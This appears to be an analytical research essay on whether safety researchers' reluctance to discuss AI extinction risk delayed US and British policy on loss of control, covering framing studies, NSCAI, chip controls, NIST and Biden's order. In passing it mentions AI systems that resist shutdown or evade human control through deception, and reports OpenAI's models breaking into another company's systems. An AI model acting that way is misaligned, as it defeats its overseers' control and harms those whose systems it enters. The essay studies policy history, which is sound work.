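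The same problem affects other episodes Soares mentions. After Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario about fast AI progress, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends were dismayed that Vance seemed set on a race, but Soares was encouraged that he was engaging with the real issue. Evidently, an official can take loss of control seriously and still conclude that his country should move fast on AI.

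Cruz's later behaviour is some evidence against the view that blunt warnings put politicians off. In September 2026 he was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. LaCasse relays a Semafor report in which people who knew about the talks said that Jacob Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. But he had a kind of credibility that no think-tank fellow had, because he was leaving one of the companies he was warning about. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

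### What the public makes of extinction

Researchers in Washington worried about losing credibility with officials, but most of the experiments on framing have used members of the public. The two groups can react differently, since a Senate aide's job includes thinking about unlikely disasters and most voters have no reason to think about them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Some participants read five of these items about catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as bias or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes.

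The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The second experiment gave tentative evidence of a 0.42-point drop, on a ten-point scale, in how serious people thought those harms would be, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people still worried more about present harms than about extinction.

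Hoes and Gilardi's finding is good evidence against the idea that talk of extinction makes ordinary readers forget about bias and lost jobs. It doesn't settle whether such talk distracts institutions such as Senate committees, which have a limited number of hearing days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines, their results also can't show whether people trust a speaker less after he mentions extinction.

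*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages would make people act. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest overall, and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This gives some support to the old habit of talking about weapons, at least with conservative audiences.

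The method measures only the relative appeal of the messages, so one theme would come last even if people found all 18 moving. It measures that appeal by willingness to sign a petition or contact a representative, and someone can believe a warning without doing either.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. How abstract the risk seems may matter more than the subject itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which describes another experiment on the public, suggests that vivid stories work better, particularly when they show how the risk affects individual people.

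A British trial had similar results. The research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The essay also says, citing the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public attitudes to AI, that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work at that foundation, describe concern in their paper as steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. The surveys may have asked different questions, but the reported fall is too doubtful to rely on.

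The Seismic Foundation's own survey gives a better indication of how much AI matters to voters. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. When asked about specific effects, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI might cause human extinction, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that public pressure will produce rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. This is the indirect argument again, aimed at voters instead of the Pentagon. The essay that reports the British trial describes extinction as the wrong way to start a conversation with the public, but praises ControlAI for using it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians.

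A small survey at Harvard suggests how blunt argument affects people who choose to listen. Eighty-nine people answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, and their estimates were already very high. But the pattern would have mattered in Washington, where a newly worried staffer would probably have asked an expert for a second opinion.

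Public indifference can affect officials too. García Martínez brings polls and newspaper articles to her briefings because parliamentarians are more likely to engage with a subject when they think their constituents care about it. A member of Congress who privately fears extinction, but knows that voters rank it last, has a good reason to praise Soares's book in private and not give it a public endorsement for its cover.

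### Would it have worked earlier?

The friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047 was impressed by the book's endorsements, and said they suggested the Overton window was not quite where the friend had thought. But the friend remained unsure whether the bill should have been blunter. People had seen courage work in 2025, but it might not have worked in 2023.

The same caution applies even more to 2019 or 2021. Akash visited Congress after GPT-4 and the pause letter, when staffers were desperate for anyone who could explain AI to them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 where the discussion turned existential as members aired their own anxieties. Neither event shows how the same people would have reacted to a stranger with the same message five years earlier.

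Some earlier attempts went badly, though the commenter who failed at AI policy work in Washington in 2018 blamed their own poor social skills. The governors gave Musk a respectful hearing in 2017, but he was already famous. A junior researcher could have tested whether the fear of losing credibility was justified by talking bluntly about extinction in a few meetings in 2021, at some risk to their own reputation. There is no public record of anyone doing so.

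In 2021, García Martínez could have brought the same patience and explanation of loss of control to a lawmaker's office, but would have had no list of signatures to show.

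## Did it delay attention to loss of control?

By early 2023 the US government had adopted several AI policies that safety-motivated researchers had tried to influence. It is fairly easy to check whether those policies dealt with loss of control, but much harder to say whether more candour about existential risk would have produced better policies, or produced them sooner.

### The commission's report of 2021

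Congress told the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) to recommend ways of advancing AI for defence and national security. In March 2021, NSCAI presented its final report as "a strategy for winning the AI era". Klare (2021) described two years of work on bringing AI quickly into military operations, though his headline, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, was about the commission's warnings that this could escalate a conflict.

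The chapter on testing comes nearest to discussing loss of control. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of that chapter, warns that AI systems are often brittle, that it is hard to predict where they will fail, and that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. It calls for more research on robustness, an entirely new kind of testing, and monitoring of systems while they run, so that the government can fix serious flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters". The reason it gives is practical, that leaders won't adopt unreliable AI and Congress won't pay for it.

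Arnold and Toner made much the same argument about accidents a few months later. The commissioners' summary does not discuss a system that pursues its own aims or resists correction.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the commissioners, but his membership isn't evidence of which passages he shaped. There is better evidence of what safety-motivated groups asked for. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) is a joint submission to the commission from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research centre that Stuart Russell founded.

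The three groups began with pandemics, climate change, failures in complex systems, autonomous weapons and political instability. They asked for officials on the National Security Council to coordinate AI policy, safety standards in Pentagon purchasing, talks with rival countries about AI safety, and more federal money for safety research. They brought up AGI in a recommendation about intelligence forecasts, writing that its possible arrival deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". They cited an essay by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger in support, although Russell was one of the best-known writers on the subject.

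These groups named the danger to a government body in 2020, but briefly and without explaining there how AGI might escape control. It is hard to tell what difference they made. NSCAI's final report also recommended more research on making AI safe and a standing body of experts, but the commissioners had already proposed an expert body in March 2020, six months before the groups wrote.

NSCAI also offered a route to Congress, since it supplied draft legislation and executive orders with its recommendations. A group with a finished proposal on loss of control could have had it delivered in the form legislators prefer, if it had first convinced the commissioners.

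### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Toner told 80,000 Hours that the distinction between the two is important. CSET's research had focused on the equipment, and she thinks the case for restricting it is straightforward. Restricting the chips involves more trade-offs. CSET therefore has a better claim to some credit for the equipment controls than for the chip controls, which have since received far more attention.

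Some version of the controls might well have come without CSET. The first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei, and Toner said that China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would take this kind of action.

Officials did not present the controls as protection against loss of control. Toner recalled that they first talked about China's military and its human rights abuses. Observers soon noticed that these reasons fitted the policy badly, because a drone carries a small chip and image recognition doesn't need a giant data centre. Officials then talked more about stopping China from building very advanced AI, which she thought made more sense. Someone worried about loss of control could support that aim, since fewer countries would be able to build dangerous systems, but the controls did nothing to stop an American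 company from losing control of its own systems.

The export controls were still useful to people worried about loss of control. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, argued in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) that the controls on chip-making equipment help keep the world's chip-making in a single supply chain, to which governments could later attach safety measures. He also proposed that the government track advanced chips, and suggested using the threshold in the October 2022 controls to decide which ones.

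### NIST's advice to stop

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to the subject in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying any system that presented unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until they could manage those risks. NIST also told them to have ways of switching off systems that behave in unintended ways.

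A researcher who wanted companies to halt dangerous work could therefore quote NIST, a federal agency, four months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. But NIST's framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides which risks it can accept. NIST also assumed that the off switch would work, and gave no advice on handling a system capable enough to stop people from shutting it down.

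NIST wrote the framework in public, with workshops and drafts open for comment, and researchers who studied catastrophic risk took part. Comparing the drafts with the comments might show whether one of these researchers suggested the passage about stopping. Without that comparison, crediting them would be a guess, because the idea could also have come from aviation or nuclear power, where engineers stop work when a risk is intolerable.

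### Britain's strategy of 2021

The British government spoke earlier and more directly than NIST. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose aims do not match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The idea already had support near the top of government. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, discussed existential risk in a speech that year and quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had written a book about it. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's former chief adviser, had followed online debates about AGI for years.

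This makes Britain a rough test of whether early official concern leads to early action. The strategy included plans to assess long-term risks, but the large commitments came much later. The government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, 19 months after the strategy and nearly five months after the release of ChatGPT. In Wiblin and Harris's interview with Tantum Collins, published that October, Rob Wiblin said it was still a little hard to find out exactly what the money was for. The Bletchley summit took place in November.

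The US and British governments announced AI safety institutes within a week of each other in 2023, even though Britain had said in 2021 that it took the risk of losing control of AI seriously and the White House had played it down in 2016. Britain may still have moved more easily because its officials had already accepted that the subject was serious.

The British and American decisions weren't independent, because the Americans announced theirs at a summit Britain was hosting. Britain also gave its institute much more money, and an early start may be part of the reason. The official warning that British officials read was a single sentence in a strategy document, so their inaction can't show what American officials would have done after years of frank briefings.

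### Would officials have listened?

Avoiding existential-risk language could have delayed Washington's attention to loss of control only if some officials would have listened to a warning before ChatGPT, researchers would have had a usable policy to offer them, and someone with power would have acted on that policy.

Earlier action required all three conditions, so it was much less likely than any one of them. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of earlier action would be 12.5%. Candour could have improved all three at once, because officials who take a danger seriously ask for proposals, and researchers then write them. If it had raised each chance to 70%, the chance of earlier action would be about 34%. These numbers are only illustrations, but because all three conditions were needed, a critic of the norm has to prove more than that officials were open-minded.

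Collins has some first-hand knowledge of how officials would have reacted. Wiblin suggested to him that in 2021 people in the White House might have laughed at the idea that AI systems could develop their own goals and try to disempower humanity. Collins neither confirmed nor denied this. He told Wiblin and Harris that concerns that had seemed "sci-fi, tinfoil-hat" a couple of years earlier were increasingly mainstream, but that officials would still be less inclined to take someone seriously if that person echoed science fiction.

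However, Collins thought that officials already understood the basic problem in another form. When one person acts for another, the two may want different things, and a manager who rewards staff for writing as many reports as possible may not get the work he wanted. Governments deal with this all the time. A policymaker would probably not take seriously a story about a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips, but could follow one about a powerful agent with the wrong incentives. Researchers in 2021 could have tried to explain loss of control this way instead of using science fiction or avoiding the subject.

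News of the danger had also reached people close to power. One forum writer cites a count of 150 officials from Joe Biden's transition team who had Twitter accounts in 2021. About 40 per cent followed Ezra Klein and about a quarter followed Matthew Yglesias, two journalists who had discussed AI risk. Following a journalist doesn't mean reading a particular article, but these officials could easily have come across the subject.

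Some officials would probably have listened to a sober explanation of loss of control in 2021, especially from someone they already trusted. The governors had listened to Musk in 2017. Officials would have been much less likely to put loss of control ahead of Covid-19 or competition with China. The openness Akash found among congressional staffers in 2023 is weak evidence about earlier years, because by then ChatGPT had made AI a priority for them.

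### Was there anything to ask for?

Muehlhauser published his 12 ideas on 17 April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, because many people had been asking him for some. He wrote openly that he hoped they would reduce existential risk. They included a licence to develop the most capable models, tests by independent auditors, security features on chips, and clearer liability for harm. He also wanted a quick way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency, since as far as he knew most data centres had no power switch for this.

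As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked out any of these ideas in enough detail for the government to adopt it immediately, although experts had begun to draft details for most of them. He also warned that some might do more harm than good. About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds.

In 2021, disagreement was as much of a problem as lack of effort. Muehlhauser had by then spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. They did not agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of existential catastrophe, which would have made it hard to advise Congress on whether to slow AI down.

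They did have plenty of ideas to argue about. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes a questionnaire that the think tank sent to 229 knowledgeable people in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy had commissioned it. The 107 respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The survey defined these goals as less specific than a particular intervention, so none was close to being a bill. Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the results only to people who requested access, and expected them to follow its sharing policy, so a congressional staffer looking for suggestions would have been unlikely to come across it.

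Several of Muehlhauser's ideas also had older versions. Arnold and Toner had called for incident reports and testing in 2021, the three groups had asked NSCAI for more safety research in 2020, and Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying ways to monitor computing hardware in 2018. These were fairly mild requests. Early versions are harder to find for policies that would stop a company from building something dangerous, such as a licence requirement or an emergency shutdown. A cautious researcher in 2021 therefore had policies to ask for, but few that would have dealt with loss of control.

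One person reportedly left a promising government career because the field had nothing to ask for, which fits this picture. But the story is second-hand, and nobody has said what the job was, or whether the person could have pushed for incident reporting or research money and decided that neither was worth the effort.

### Did silence cause the shortage?

Critics of the norm can reply that researchers had few proposals because they avoided the people who would have used them. Akash visited congressional offices and learned from their requests that they want draft legislation. A researcher who never talks to a staffer about loss of control won't find out what kind of proposal the staffer could use, and has no deadline for writing one.

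A reader made a similar complaint as early as 2021, after Muehlhauser explained how hard it was to choose goals. The reader, who had helped governments with long-term planning, was surprised. When the reader had asked people at several organisations, including CSET and the Future of Life Institute, about gaps in the field, they repeatedly said that nobody was doing policy research and that it was another organisation's job. The reader found it fairly easy to suggest policies, such as clarifying who is responsible when the military buys software. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with its conclusions.

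His reply supports both sides. The experts were talking freely to one another, so silence towards officials doesn't explain why they failed to agree. But because they worked in private, officials had no chance to tell them which ideas were practical, and other researchers could not easily build on their work.

In 2023 people on LessWrong debated why the field had been so unprepared when the world suddenly took an interest. Many of their explanations had nothing to do with a fear of looking strange. Some had expected a clever individual or small team to build AGI somewhere like a basement, which would leave governments with little to regulate. A former colleague of Ord's at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled dozens of subjects that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. A researcher at an AI company had expected to persuade people gradually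 and ask for more as support grew. If they had foreseen such a sudden change, they would have wanted more "huge asks" ready.

Others blamed deliberate reticence. A volunteer organiser who had built public resources on AI safety said that the field's thinkers had very little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. In a separate discussion, a writer said that many effective altruists and members of the overlapping rationalist community, including people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had consciously tried over the years to keep AI risk from becoming a prominent political issue. This is one of the plainest admissions of deliberate avoidance, but it concerns politics in general, and the writer doesn't say that anyone gave such advice to think-tank researchers in Washington.

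The years since 2023 provide a partial test, because if silence had been the main cause of the shortage, open discussion should have ended it. Some proposals did appear quickly. Anderljung and colleagues published theirs three months after Muehlhauser listed his tentative ideas in a blog post. Biden's order followed in October, just over six months after the post, and included federal requirements that resembled the weaker ideas on the list.

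But people who speak openly still find it hard to know what to ask for. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Vance read, is open about its worries. Yet in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, its staff say there are "only a few specific policies" with which they are entirely comfortable. They sketch two: a select committee on AGI, and a chip policy that would include a registry and a way to refit data centres to run AI models but not train them. In *John Bridge's Shortform*, Bridge finds a similar shortage among longtermist lawyers, and attributes it partly to not knowing what good government would look like in a world with transformative AI.

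The shortage therefore seems to be due more to the difficulty of the problem than to silence about it. But silence probably made the shortage worse, because a field that can turn rough ideas into usable proposals in six months could have started earlier.

### Would anyone have acted?

A researcher with a finished proposal in 2021 would still have had trouble finding someone in government to give it to. Collins told Wiblin and Harris in October 2023 that the US government had no clear body to coordinate its work on AI. That work was split among several White House teams, the National Security Council, NIST, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and Congress. The three groups that wrote to NSCAI had asked in 2020 for officials to coordinate it. Their request didn't mention loss of control, but it might have done more to address that problem than another warning.

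The technology was also less alarming then. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs and some working code, and few people outside the field had used it. Even some participants in the LessWrong debate admitted that they had paid little attention to this kind of AI before GPT-3. An official would have had to confront the industry over a danger that many specialists did not yet see in existing systems.

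Officials who believed the warning might also have done the opposite of what researchers wanted. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and its recommendations did not mention AI safety. The commissioners evidently took AGI seriously and concluded that the United States should get it first. An official who heard about AGI in 2019, before Hinton and Bengio warned the public about extinction, could easily have reached the same conclusion.

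Even when policymakers listen to warnings, they often do very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a forum on AGI that the federation and the Future of Life Institute held in the US Capitol in September 2025, and lists policy options. The institute had mentioned AGI only briefly in its 2020 submission. Ten months after the forum, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were still only introducing a bill to let the government shut down a rogue model.

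### What the quieter work had ready in 2023

Some of the indirect work may have led to earlier action. Collins said that five years earlier he had worried about how few people could explain an idea from San Francisco in terms that people in Washington understood, and that he was very glad this had changed. CSET had existed for roughly those five years, and the network of fellows grew during the same period.

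This was partly planned. In 2021 Muehlhauser advised people without a clear policy goal to spend years building credibility so that they could help during a future "AI crunch time", which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The surge of interest came before 2025, but by then Buchanan was at the White House, Matheny ran RAND, and Open Philanthropy's fellows would soon be working for senators who were writing AI legislation.

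Biden's executive order on AI, signed 11 months after the release of ChatGPT, mentioned the evasion of human control through deception. Officials who had heard only about China would have been unlikely to think of that phrase. Somebody who understood the problem probably suggested it, and the obvious candidates are people in the network that had formed since 2018. However, it is not publicly known who wrote the clause.

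The chip controls are a weaker example. A commenter who had been in Washington since about early 2022 described limiting China's supply of AI chips as a prerequisite for more American AI regulation, presumably because companies resist rules their rivals can ignore. But Toner told 80,000 Hours that officials had not enforced the equipment controls very rigorously and had granted many licences. She also said that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, now defined winning against China as having a larger share of the chip market, which would mean selling China more chips. Officials can easily drop a safety measure they adopted to compete once they change their minds about how to compete.

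None of this shows that silence was necessary. The network was useful in 2023 because its members knew about AI and had jobs in the right places, and some of them might have got those jobs even if they had been frank about loss of control. People who worked openly on extinction risk had also prepared. Someone at the Center for AI Safety said in the LessWrong debate that in 2022 they had already expected the surge of interest. They said they had cut back on technical research to work on outreach, and had held a finished paper for months to release it after GPT-4.

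### Which explanation has the most support?

The table ranks five explanations for when officials paid attention to loss of control, from best to least supported. Several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officials waited until ChatGPT and GPT-4 made powerful AI visible | Britain said in 2021 that it took the risk seriously but, like the United States, made its large commitments in 2023 | Only two countries, and they influenced each other |
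| Researchers could not agree on what to ask for | Muehlhauser doubted in 2021 that any goal was clearly good, and open advocates still have few proposals | Most of the testimony comes from a major funder and people near it |
| Silence left researchers less prepared, at a cost of months | They worked in private and rarely met officials, then produced proposals quickly once officials asked | The field was tiny and might have been unprepared anyway |
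| Indirect work brought action forward | Trained people were in place, and Biden's order named the evasion of human control | The clause's author is unknown, and frank people might have got the same jobs |
| Silence delayed federal action by years | Some officials could probably have followed a plain explanation in 2021 | There were few strong proposals and nobody was in charge |

Avoiding existential-risk language probably delayed attention to loss of control by several months. If researchers had drafted the proposals they wrote between April and October 2023 in 2021 and 2022 instead, officials might have had usable proposals when ChatGPT appeared, and an order like Biden's might have come in the spring of 2023. A delay of years seems unlikely, because some official would have had to be willing to act on loss of control before the public had seen a chatbot. Even the British government, which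 had said in writing that it took the risk seriously, did little of substance.

Several records could change this ranking. Drafts of Biden's order and the related correspondence would show who proposed the clause on deception and where that person had worked. NSCAI's internal papers might show whether Matheny or anyone else raised loss of control and how the other commissioners responded. British files from 2021 to 2023 would show whether ministers assigned anyone to the risk named in their strategy. The private work on policy goals that Muehlhauser mentioned would be especially useful, because silence would rank higher if that work contained detailed proposals that nobody showed to an official.

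It would also help to ask people who worked in the White House and on congressional committees between 2019 and 2022 what they had heard about loss of control and what they could have done about it. The person who left government because they had nothing to ask for could say how much influence they had, and whether any of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas would have persuaded them to stay.
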